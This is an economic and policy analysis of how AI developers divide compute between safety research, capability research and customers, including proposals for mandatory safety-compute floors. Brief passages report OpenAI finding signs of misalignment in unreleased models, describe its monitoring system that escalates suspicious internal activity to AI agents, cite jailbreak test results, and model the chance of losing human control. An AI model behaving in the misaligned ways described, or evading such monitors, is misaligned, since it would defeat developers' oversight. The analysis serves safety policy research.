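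The founders' control of Anthropic lasts until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The board will later split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that nobody can replace all the directors at once. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that large American companies have mostly dropped this arrangement for yearly elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee.

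In other industries, protection from shareholders doesn't reliably lead to more research. Julian Atanassov (2013) studied American state laws that made hostile takeovers harder and found that affected companies produced fewer patents, with fewer citations per patent. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian (2018) found the opposite when they compared companies by the number of takeover defences in their own rules. Managers who don't fear shareholders are free to be patient, but also to be lazy or to pursue projects they happen to like.

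At Anthropic, slow safety research therefore depends heavily on what the founders and trustees want. thezvi doubts the Trust would add much protection, because he considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and because he believes the founders and employees together could overrule it. The Los Angeles Times column raises the question of what would happen if trustees decided the founders had lost their commitment to safety, a situation that has not yet arisen.

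### Will investors reward safety or squeeze it?

Anthropic told prospective investors in its draft that building reliable and trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it". Businesses are more likely to buy a model that doesn't leak their data or damage their systems, and a developer could lose customers and have to pay damages after a serious accident. On this view, selling shares should help safety research, because investors will pay more for a company that avoids disasters. The money raised also makes a bad year less likely to interrupt a slow project. Hindustan Times reported that, on the day of the listing, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure and said that its improved finances had strengthened its resolve.

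The sale offers limited support for this view. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to humanity could lead some investors to value the shares less. Anthropic later warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if this reduced near-term shareholder value, and investors still paid more than its original asking price. But they may have bought the shares because revenue was growing so fast, and either ignored the warning or expected Anthropic never to act on it. The price therefore doesn't show whether they wanted more safety research.

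Customers and investors, like insurers, are likely to reward safety work they can see. A buyer can compare two models' records on data leaks more easily than their developers' theoretical research, so market rewards will probably favour quick-payoff work.

Anthropic's spending commitments are one reason some people expect a listing to put pressure on safety work. Its amended filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The cash it held at the end of September and the money from the two share sales came to about $237 billion. That would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate, without any revenue from customers. The later payments are much larger in total, so Anthropic may still need to sell more shares.

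The founders can use their votes to refuse an investor's demand to cut research, but they can't make anybody buy new shares at a good price. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic acknowledged in its draft that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Such decisions would be easiest while the company has plenty of cash and hardest after a few disappointing quarters. Stein's model predicts that managers have more reason to improve current earnings when they expect to sell shares soon.

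A private developer that returns to investors every few months may care as much about its latest results as a listed one. OpenAI has delayed its public share sale to the first half of 2027 and is still raising money privately. It now seeks at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after a plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more drew less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* links the company's need for funds to heavy spending on infrastructure. The difference may be that OpenAI can show its figures to a few large investors who have time to ask about research, whereas Anthropic's figures go to everyone.

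Earlier share sales give some reason for concern about research quality. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that listed their shares with others that applied to list but withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the stock market falls soon after they apply, so he used those falls to separate the effect of listing from differences between the companies. After listing, companies produced about as many patents as they otherwise would have, but later inventors cited those patents roughly 40 percent less. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside.

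A safety team could suffer in the same way, because researchers who become rich from their shares may leave to start companies or work elsewhere. But some may stay because they care about the work, and listed shares give Anthropic another way to attract replacements. The companies Bernstein studied were also mostly much smaller than Anthropic, and few had founders with such lasting control.

So far, Anthropic's behaviour doesn't suggest that investors have forced it to hurry. Within two weeks of listing, it announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model, even though thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unilaterally. But a delay of several weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than funding a project for eight years, and Anthropic chose to delay when its cash reserves were at their highest.

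The period after insiders can sell more of their shares will be more informative. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies slowed the growth of their R&D and other investment when more of their chief executives' shares were about to become available for sale. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until about mid-May 2027, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day. The founders must wait up to a year.

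## What AI developers disclose and how they behave when compute is short

AI developers disclose little about how they divide their compute. None appears to have published a figure that separates slow-payoff safety research from quick-payoff safety work. The available figures cover safety work as a whole, and most come from Anthropic. Some evidence of what developers do under pressure comes from a promise OpenAI made to its safety researchers in 2023, decisions to slow down in 2026, and Chinese companies that have worked under American chip controls since 2022.

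### Who gets the chips in a shortage

AI chips were scarce in 2026. By May, the price of an hour on one had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The paper lists Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of the tight supply.

Anthropic's paying customers received a shrinking share of its compute despite the shortage. They accounted for at most 44 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2025. Gan, whose model takes its starting point from the company's filing, puts the upper limit at 38 percent for all of 2025 and 27 percent for early 2026.

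Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers still grew, though. Gan notes that the company's total compute spending doubled about every six months over this period, so it roughly quadrupled in a year. At that rate, spending on paying customers grew about two and a half times, while spending on everything else grew about fivefold. These figures show how Anthropic divides new compute, but not what it would cut if a law stopped its total from growing, because it has never had to make that choice.

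OpenAI is larger than Anthropic and discloses less. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had compute equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Anthropic probably had over 1 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In an older estimate, Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and training. That split is close to Anthropic's recent one, but the estimate includes no figure for safety.

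### What Anthropic's 6 percent includes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that safety takes about 6 percent of research compute. If the sample week was typical of the first half of the year, safety research used about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute, including compute used to serve customers.

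The sample covered 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). One week is short for a company whose largest training runs last for months. If such a run was under way that week, the safety share would have been lower than in a week between runs, even if the safety teams used the same number of chips.

According to Infobae, the 6 percent Anthropic reported covers alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, includes both quick fixes and theory that may take years to become useful. Evaluations are mostly tests of the current or next model. Anthropic could therefore move most of its interpretability compute to pre-release tests and still report 6 percent.

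Anthropic calls its safety share conservative because, when work helps safety and capability equally, it counts that work as capability work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, propose a stricter convention that counts compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute. Pure safety projects take 3 units, projects that mainly help safety take another 3, and projects that help safety and capabilities equally take 5. The safety share would probably be 6 percent under Anthropic's convention and would be 3 percent under Dean and Larsen's. A developer that wanted to look generous could count all three groups and report 11 percent. A regulator comparing two companies would need to know which convention each had used. Business Today reports that Anthropic has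 acknowledged that the industry has no standard method.

Anthropic found a safety share of 12 percent for research carried out by AI agents, twice the overall 6 percent. If the agents' compute is part of the same research total, it can be at most half, because 12 percent of half is already 6 percent of the whole. If the agents use a quarter of the total, the safety share of the remaining compute is 4 percent. Large training runs may explain the difference, because they use huge numbers of chips, mainly to make a model more capable.

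The use of agents also weakens the argument that theoretical research could avoid the effects of a compute cap because it needs few chips. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A theorist who once needed only a salary may now use several agents to check proofs or run small experiments, so a compute shortage would slow their work too.

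Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data so they can check such measurements. Regular figures would be much more useful than figures for a single week, since they could show whether the safety share falls when a large training run begins or the company has a bad quarter.

### Counting people and papers

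Staff numbers are a useful second measure because safety research depends on people as well as chips. After the main developers declined to provide any, a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Her column in Mint reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees.

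Glass.ai counted 373 people working on safety by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It included people on temporary safety fellowships and outsiders who had been paid for finding bugs, which would make the count too high. It would also have missed employees who don't describe their work online, and job titles often don't reveal it, because many researchers at these companies are called "member of technical staff". Its definition of safety included security and preventing harm to users' mental health, so many of the 373 probably do quick-payoff work.

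OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks, because safety is part of all its key teams. That may be true, but spreading safety work across teams also makes it harder to measure. An engineer who spends one day a week on safeguards could count as one safety employee, a fifth of one, or none.

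| Measure | Safety share | Fraction of what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sample week, July 2026 | About 6% | Compute for AI research | One week; work that helps both aims equally counts as capability |
| Research by Anthropic's AI agents, same week | About 12% | Compute for research by agents | Probably leaves out the largest training runs |
| Estimate from Anthropic's accounts, first half of 2026 | About 4% | All compute spending | Assumes the sample week was typical |
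| Glass.ai's count at four developers | About 3.4% | Estimated total staff | Relies on public profiles and a broad definition of safety |

Publications are a poorer guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The analysis counts a short post the same as a major paper, and its author acknowledges that Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams started publishing more.

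A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised a more basic objection. Developers keep most of their research on language model capabilities secret, so safety's share of published research can be very different from its share of all research. A company that stopped publishing its capability research would look safer by this measure even if the research itself had not changed.

Unlike compute totals, titles and abstracts often let a reader tell whether a project is a test for the next release or an attempt at something more distant. Dean and Larsen propose adding this kind of information to compute accounts. Developers would publish their compute split every two weeks, with short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used. Outsiders could sort the descriptions by how soon each project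 was likely to be useful, and so estimate how much of this compute went to longer-term work. With only 30 projects per report the estimate would be rough, but it would improve as reports accumulated.

Their accounts would also list misuse filters separately from other research without capability benefits. In their hypothetical example, customers use 21 percent of compute, misuse filters 4 percent, capability research 64 percent and other research 4 percent, while 7 percent of the chips sit idle. Listing the filters separately would remove one large item of quick-payoff work from the safety total, although evaluations and interpretability would still share a category.

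### A fifth of OpenAI's chips

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. This remains the best-known attempt by a frontier developer to protect slow-payoff safety research.

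OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it, following Sutskever and Leike's resignations in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20 percent, and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips even though the team had never come close to using its promised share. When he left, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

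Fortune's sources were anonymous and may have been biased against OpenAI because their team had just been disbanded. But Leike's account matches theirs, and he had little to gain by inventing the shortage. Why OpenAI's leaders refused the requests is less clear. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the board members who voted to dismiss Altman, and he lost most of his influence when Altman returned a few days later. A team whose leader had fallen out with the chief executive might have struggled to get chips at any company.

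No law limited OpenAI's compute during this period. Epoch AI estimates that the company's total grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later. If the reports are right, a slow-payoff team was short of chips while the company's supply quadrupled. Uncapped growth therefore doesn't protect such research, and a regulator shouldn't assume that a capped developer would have supported it without the cap.

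The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by a certain date. If OpenAI had given the team a fifth of the chips it had at the end of 2023, about 20,000 H100 equivalents, and had never taken any back, the team would have had 5 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 and little more than 1 percent at the end of 2025. "Secured" might have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. OpenAI could also have given the team very little for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth without breaking the promise.

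OpenAI researchers outside safety also had trouble getting compute for long-term work. Early in 2026, the Financial Times' *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reported that the company had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for compute, and those working on other kinds of model often received too little or none. One former employee said that companies in the AI race have "less of a luxury to slow down". OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said that long-term research still took most of the company's compute.

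The two sides may have meant different things by long-term research. A better training method for the language model after next is a long-term project, but everybody at OpenAI can see how it would help ChatGPT. The complaints came from people whose work had no such link to the main product, and much slow-payoff safety research also lacks one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks would predict this, since executives have far more numbers to track for a growing product than for experimental research.

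There are similar complaints about Google DeepMind, but the evidence is thin. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers its author knows there seem to find it harder than others to get resources or permission to publish. Google has more compute than any other company in the industry, about a quarter of the world's total by Epoch AI's estimate, so any shortage in its safety teams would also reflect its priorities.

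### Slowing down by choice in 2026

OpenAI changed its priorities in August 2026 after finding signs of misalignment in unreleased models. It paused training of Astra, its next model, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it built new safeguards. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models.

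This is the closest thing to a real trial of a cap on capability research. In theory, such a cap could help safety research by leaving some chips without a more valuable use, and Altman's account fits that prediction. But OpenAI slowed down because it was worried about safety, and that worry would have led it to spend more on safety anyway. A company forced to slow down by a law it disliked might have used the spare chips to serve customers instead.

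Altman also didn't say how much of the compute went to research. Monitoring alone could account for a large part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, gives OpenAI's estimate of that overhead. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent is added to the compute used by the model runs that OpenAI monitors. It is not the share of the company's chips, budget or researchers devoted to safety.

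The new system monitors every run of Astra. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also monitors trial-and-error training and tests in which the model can use tools. Detectors that use little compute examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to a series of increasingly powerful AI agents, which investigate and decide what to do.

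Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, and 40 of them go to model runs that it has to monitor. Monitoring those runs would then need another 8 units. If safety research used 4 units, as in the estimate for Anthropic, this single quick-payoff measure would use twice as much compute as all safety research. Under a cap on total compute, the developer would have to take the 8 units from other uses. It could take them from capability research or from customers, but it could also easily take compute from a research team with no deadline.

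Monitoring may also give developers a new reason to fund some slow research. Detectors that read a model's internal activity build on years of work in interpretability, which had few practical uses when it began. If monitoring adds a fifth to the cost of running a model, a discovery that halved that added cost would save a lot of money. This would mainly benefit interpretability projects that promised cheaper or more accurate detectors, and would do much less for research on overseeing systems far more capable than today's.

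Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did in August, but by the end of November it had announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its latest model. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and was not reacting to an incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

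The staff transfers may matter more for research than the delay itself. Moving well over 100 technical employees to safety and related work would more than double Anthropic's safety staff within months if Glass.ai's count of 119 was roughly right. The real proportional increase must be smaller, since Anthropic says it had many more safety staff than Glass.ai found. Some of those transferred will presumably return to their old teams when training restarts, so an eight-year project could not count on keeping them.

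It is even less clear what happened to the chips intended for the delayed training run. Anthropic could probably have sold that compute to customers, in which case the delay would have cost little in the short run. Its share price rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

### Chinese developers under American chip controls

Unlike the developers discussed so far, Chinese developers could not choose how much to slow down when the United States barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links between chips to comply with the rules, but the United States banned it too, a year after the first ban. A weaker chip, the H20, was legal until April 2025 and again from that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200.

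The controls don't cap a company's total compute, but they make compute scarcer and more expensive for every developer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. DeepSeek's situation resembles a binding compute cap more closely than anything American developers have faced.

DeepSeek responded partly by working on efficiency. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 H800s. To make up for the slow links between chips, its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. This was quick research that saved compute, the kind a cap should make more valuable.

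It is hard to say how much of this work the controls caused. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview with Schneider, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had made real innovations but that its low costs fitted an existing trend, with the cost of training a model of a given quality falling about fourfold a year for all developers. Amodei runs a competing company and has campaigned for tighter controls, so he has reasons to play down evidence that they made a rival more inventive. Still, American developers with plenty of chips were also cutting costs, and an estimate of the controls' effect would have to subtract that general decline.

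Chinese researchers have been fairly open about what limited compute has made them give up. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less compute in training. A month later Lin Junyang, then technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to next-generation research.

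Lin's remark is the most useful one for predicting the effects of a total cap, because it concerns the choice between customers and research. Anthropic gave research the larger part of its fast-growing compute supply, while Alibaba gave customers the larger part of its tight supply. If developers generally put customers first when compute is short, a cap on total compute would hurt all research more than sales, and safety research would have to compete for what was left. But Alibaba is one of the world's largest cloud companies, with contracts to honour, and might have put customers first however many chips it had. Neither Lin nor DeepSeek named safety research among the things that suffered.

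A proper test would compare the same developer's safety work before and after the controls, but there is almost no earlier period to compare. The controls began a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and Alibaba released its first Qwen models that year, so neither had a safety programme for language models that the controls could have reduced. No Chinese developer appears to have published the share of its compute that it uses for safety work.

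Researchers can compare Chinese models with American ones instead. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. One might conclude that a company short of chips had neglected its safeguards.

An earlier test by the network equipment company Cisco makes that conclusion doubtful. Its researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on several models in January 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of them. Attacks succeeded 26 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, but 96 percent of the time against the largest version of Llama 3.1, from Meta, which had more AI chips than almost any other company. The Future of Life Institute's safety index for winter 2025 also gave grades in the D range to Meta and xAI as well as to DeepSeek,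 Alibaba and Z.ai, so poor safety results aren't limited to companies that are short of chips.

These tests also measure safeguards in finished models, which is quick-payoff work. The number of papers is the best sign of what happened to longer-term research. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety more than doubled in the year to mid-2025, so the chip controls did not stop this research from growing. But universities and state-backed laboratories write many of those papers, and the whole field was expanding quickly, so the count is weak evidence of what companies would have done with more chips.

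Developers can sometimes improve their safety work without much extra compute. DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, said very little about safety. When the company submitted a revised version to *Nature*, reviewers asked for more, and the version published in September included a safety evaluation. DeepSeek already had the chips to run such an evaluation but had lacked a reason to publish one.

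Chinese law may have influenced Chinese developers' safety budgets more than American chip controls have. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to block content such as calls to overthrow the state, so a developer may spend heavily on filters that Western safety tests don't measure. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have less reason to build safeguards because they let anyone download their models, and users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

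The shortage was uneven. Chinese companies had bought chips before each new rule took effect, some rented them in data centres abroad, and others got them from smugglers. A developer with a large stockpile might have had enough compute for a year or more. If researchers found no effect on such a company's safety work, the reason could be that the controls had not yet reduced its compute.

The controls also limit only one side of the race, so a Chinese developer that devotes scarce chips to safety falls further behind American rivals whose supply keeps growing. If a cap applied equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each would know the others faced the same limit, and none would need to sacrifice safety research to keep up with a rival that had far more compute.

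## Reserving a share of compute for safety research

A government worried that a compute or capital rule would hurt safety research could also enact a safety floor, which would require each developer to use at least a fixed fraction of its compute for safety work. No EU or state law enacted so far contains one. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to monitor their models, doesn't contain one either.

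In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities, and cited estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI papers were about safety. A third of the compute Anthropic uses for research and internal work would be about 22 percent of its total compute, while it now uses an estimated 4 percent for safety.

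### Minimum shares for customers and for safety

AI Futures Project made a more detailed proposal in August 2026. Each frontier developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute for customer inference and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The group is confident that strict limits would make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering. Before then, it wants the government and companies to test a minimum share for safety research of between 5 and 20 percent.

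The floor would start low, at around 5 percent of compute, so that companies would do little harm even if they used all of it for capability research. The government would adjust the rules until the floor seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise it to perhaps 25 percent. A 5 percent floor would hardly change how Anthropic uses its compute. Under the full proposal, Anthropic would have to double the share it uses for customers, including free users, and multiply its safety share by about six. Everything else would shrink from about 62 percent of its compute to 5 percent.

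The two minimums work together because a safety floor alone doesn't determine which other use loses compute. In Gan's racing model, a floor led developers to take compute from customers for both safety and capability research. A minimum for customers would block that response, so capability research would have to shrink instead. AI Futures Project notes that either the customer minimum or a high enough safety floor could slow capability research by itself, but it prefers a combination because that would be both feasible and safer.

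Developers could try to get around the customer minimum by selling model time to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then buying the data back. They could also train new models on records of their customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check that the customers were real. The customer minimum should still be easier to enforce than the safety floor, because cloud providers can tell training from inference, while safety and capability research can look the same from outside.

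### Publication as a deterrent

A safety floor gives developers a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. AI Futures Project proposes that auditors check whether a company has published the work, which is easier than judging what each project was for. A company that counted capability research toward the floor would pay for all the compute, while its rivals could use the published results for free. Publication would also let outsiders spot projects that obviously had nothing to do with safety.

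This deterrent is weaker than it first appears, because the floor obliges the developer to use that compute for published work anyway. Suppose a capability experiment costs 10 in chip time and would be worth 30 to the developer if kept secret, but only 5 if published, because rivals could read it. Without a floor, the developer would not run the experiment and publish it, since the result would be worth less than the chip time. Under a floor, it has to spend the 10 either way, so it would still choose the capability experiment if the best available safety experiment were worth only 2 to it. Publication therefore prevents relabelling only if it makes capability research less valuable to the developer than real safety research.

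Publication could also make the safety research less useful. A company wouldn't want to use its production code or newest algorithms in experiments if it had to publish them. Its safety teams might study older or simplified models instead, and a method for detecting deception in those models might fail on the ones that customers use. This would affect theoretical research less, since it depends less on the details of a particular product.

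The AI Futures Project suggests a compromise in which companies would have to publish all results by default, and all code apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that the company published any capability progress. But the exceptions could bring back part of the original problem. A capability gain that works only with a secret architecture is little use to rivals, so the company could publish it and lose little of its advantage.

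The group considers another method competitive with publication. A company would keep its safety research private, and auditors would check that the reserved compute went to safety. The auditors would also estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its own models, and the government would adjust the minimum share of compute accordingly. Safety teams could then work with production code, but the auditors would have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, a difficult task that publication was meant to avoid.

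A Chinese tax policy provides some evidence of how much relabelling to expect. It gave companies large tax cuts if their R&D spending passed a threshold, which the government set as a fraction of sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that companies reported significantly more R&D, but estimated that relabelling, such as counting administrative expenses as research, accounted for 24.2 percent of the reported total.

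If AI developers relabelled the same fraction of a 25 percent safety floor, about 6 percent of their compute would go to disguised capability research. This would more than double their capability research from the 5 percent that the proposal allows. The rate for AI could be lower than the Chinese figure, because the companies in the study didn't have to publish their research to get the tax cut. It could also be higher, because an auditor can distinguish office costs from research more easily than safety research from capability research. The study also offers some support for fixed thresholds, which worked better than tax credits in its simulations when relabelling was common.

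### Customers or capability research

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether the compute for a safety floor should come from customers or from capability research. Like his racing model, the model covers the 18 months after AI has automated programming and starts with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

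A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the chance of a catastrophe, here meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the main version, the regulator must ensure that customers lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the 18 months. It must also ensure that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake a developer that fell too far behind.

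The danger at any moment depends on the current model and on what safety researchers have learned so far:

danger per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger from using a model of the current capability for a month, k is the danger from each step to a more capable model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger.

In the baseline, S grows by 0.086 a month when safety research has 5 percent of compute, so the danger from a given model halves about every eight months. Half of this growth needs no dedicated compute, perhaps because the developer learns by observing the models it has released. The other half is proportional to the square root of safety research's share of compute. A share of 14.8 percent would shorten the halving time to about six months, and a share of 25 percent to about five.

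Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces the services customers receive but doesn't delay new models. Moving it from capability research delays every later model, which lowers risk by giving researchers more time to learn before each model arrives but raises it by exposing people to each model for longer. In Gan's baseline the extra learning has the larger effect, so a small transfer from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than an equal transfer from customers.

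But delay hurts customers too, because they wait longer for better models and for the end of the 18 months, when capability research stops and frees its chips. If customers could use all the freed chips, their share would jump to 95 percent at that point. Delay would then hurt them a lot, and they would do better to give up some compute now. If they could use no more than their original 45 percent, delay would hurt them little, so compute should come from capability research as well.

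Gan considers a rule that gives safety research 14.8 percent of compute and leaves customers 35.2 percent. He calculates that extra compute for safety research should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of compute at the end of the period. If they could use less, capability research should contribute. He assumes that the value of customers' services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good if the end of the period raises the value of those services by a factor of 1.343, which requires 1.343² × 35.2 percent, or 63.5 percent, of compute.

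The turning point shifts a lot when Gan changes his assumptions. In the table, "either" means the answer still depends on how many of the freed chips customers could use.

| Change from the baseline | Turning point | Which should give up compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Either |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
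| Research speed responds less to compute (exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5) | 98.2% | Capability research |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 41.1% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| The value of services grows with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Capability research |
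| Customers may lose up to 34.5% of the value of their services | 106.5% | Capability research |
| The period lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Either |

Some of the compute reserved for safety research should usually come from capability research when the loss would hardly slow that work, either because it starts with a large share or because extra chips add little to its speed. The same is true when customers have already given up a lot of compute, because each further unit is worth more to them. If safety research is very unproductive, however, slowing capability research mainly prolongs people's exposure to dangerous models.

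Gan argues that Anthropic's accounts support taking compute for safety from capability research. Under the other baseline assumptions, this is the right choice regardless of how many chips customers could use, if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. But his figure of at least 73 percent for Anthropic includes free users, safety research and the company's own use of Claude. Counting free users as customers and subtracting the estimated 4 percent for safety leaves about 62 percent, just below the 64 percent threshold. The accounts therefore don't settle the question for Anthropic, and the answer could differ at OpenAI, which spent about half its compute on research and development in 2025, according to a figure Gan cites.

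### How much a floor might reduce risk

The next table gives Gan's baseline results for rules that take all the extra safety compute from customers. Each rule reduces the value of the services customers receive by 11.5 percent and delays no model.

| Rule | Safety share of total compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% |
| Constant floor | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| Floor with two stages | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
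| Floor with twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Safety research done early protects against more of the later danger. It also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips at that stage and its models are less useful. The two-stage rule lowers the safety share after 30 percent of the capability gain, and the twelve-stage rule brings it down to 5 percent at the halfway point. If the regulator can also cut capability research, the lowest figure falls only to 50.1 percent, even if customers can't use any of the freed chips.

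These percentages follow from assumptions about risk that nobody has measured. Gan took the 75 percent starting risk from an example by AI Futures Project. He set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40 percent, which is how he reads another judgment in the same example. If the starting risk is 25 percent and a pause reduces it by the same proportion, the constant floor lowers it to 16.3 percent and the twelve-stage floor to 13.8 percent. With a starting risk of 5 percent, the results are 3.1 and 2.6 percent.

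Other assumptions could make the floor nearly useless. When Gan made safety research only a quarter as productive, with the underlying dangers unchanged, the risk without a floor rose to 97.9 percent, and a constant floor of 14.5 percent reduced it only to 96.8 percent. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the 18-month period. If the final model instead remained as dangerous to use, except where later safety research reduced the danger, the risk would be over 99 percent with or without the floor.

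A floor could even do harm if safety research achieved nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a combination of minimums that leaves capability research only 7.7 percent of compute and stretches the 18 months to 30. If safety research produced no knowledge, this combination would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with each dangerous model for longer. A floor that took compute only from customers would leave the risk unchanged in that case. Under ten other sets of assumptions about how safety research works, the combination reduced the risk by 15 to 71 points. Taking compute from capability research rather than from customers can therefore do both more good and more harm.

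Instead of a permanent share, the Institute for Progress proposes defining which kinds of automated AI research could be seriously dangerous and setting a threshold for each. Once a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff toward customers and new applications, or toward research that makes automation safer. Developers would not have to reserve compute while the risk was low. This could still fit Gan's case for early safety research if developers crossed the threshold near the start of his 18 months, but slow-payoff research may need to start years before that.

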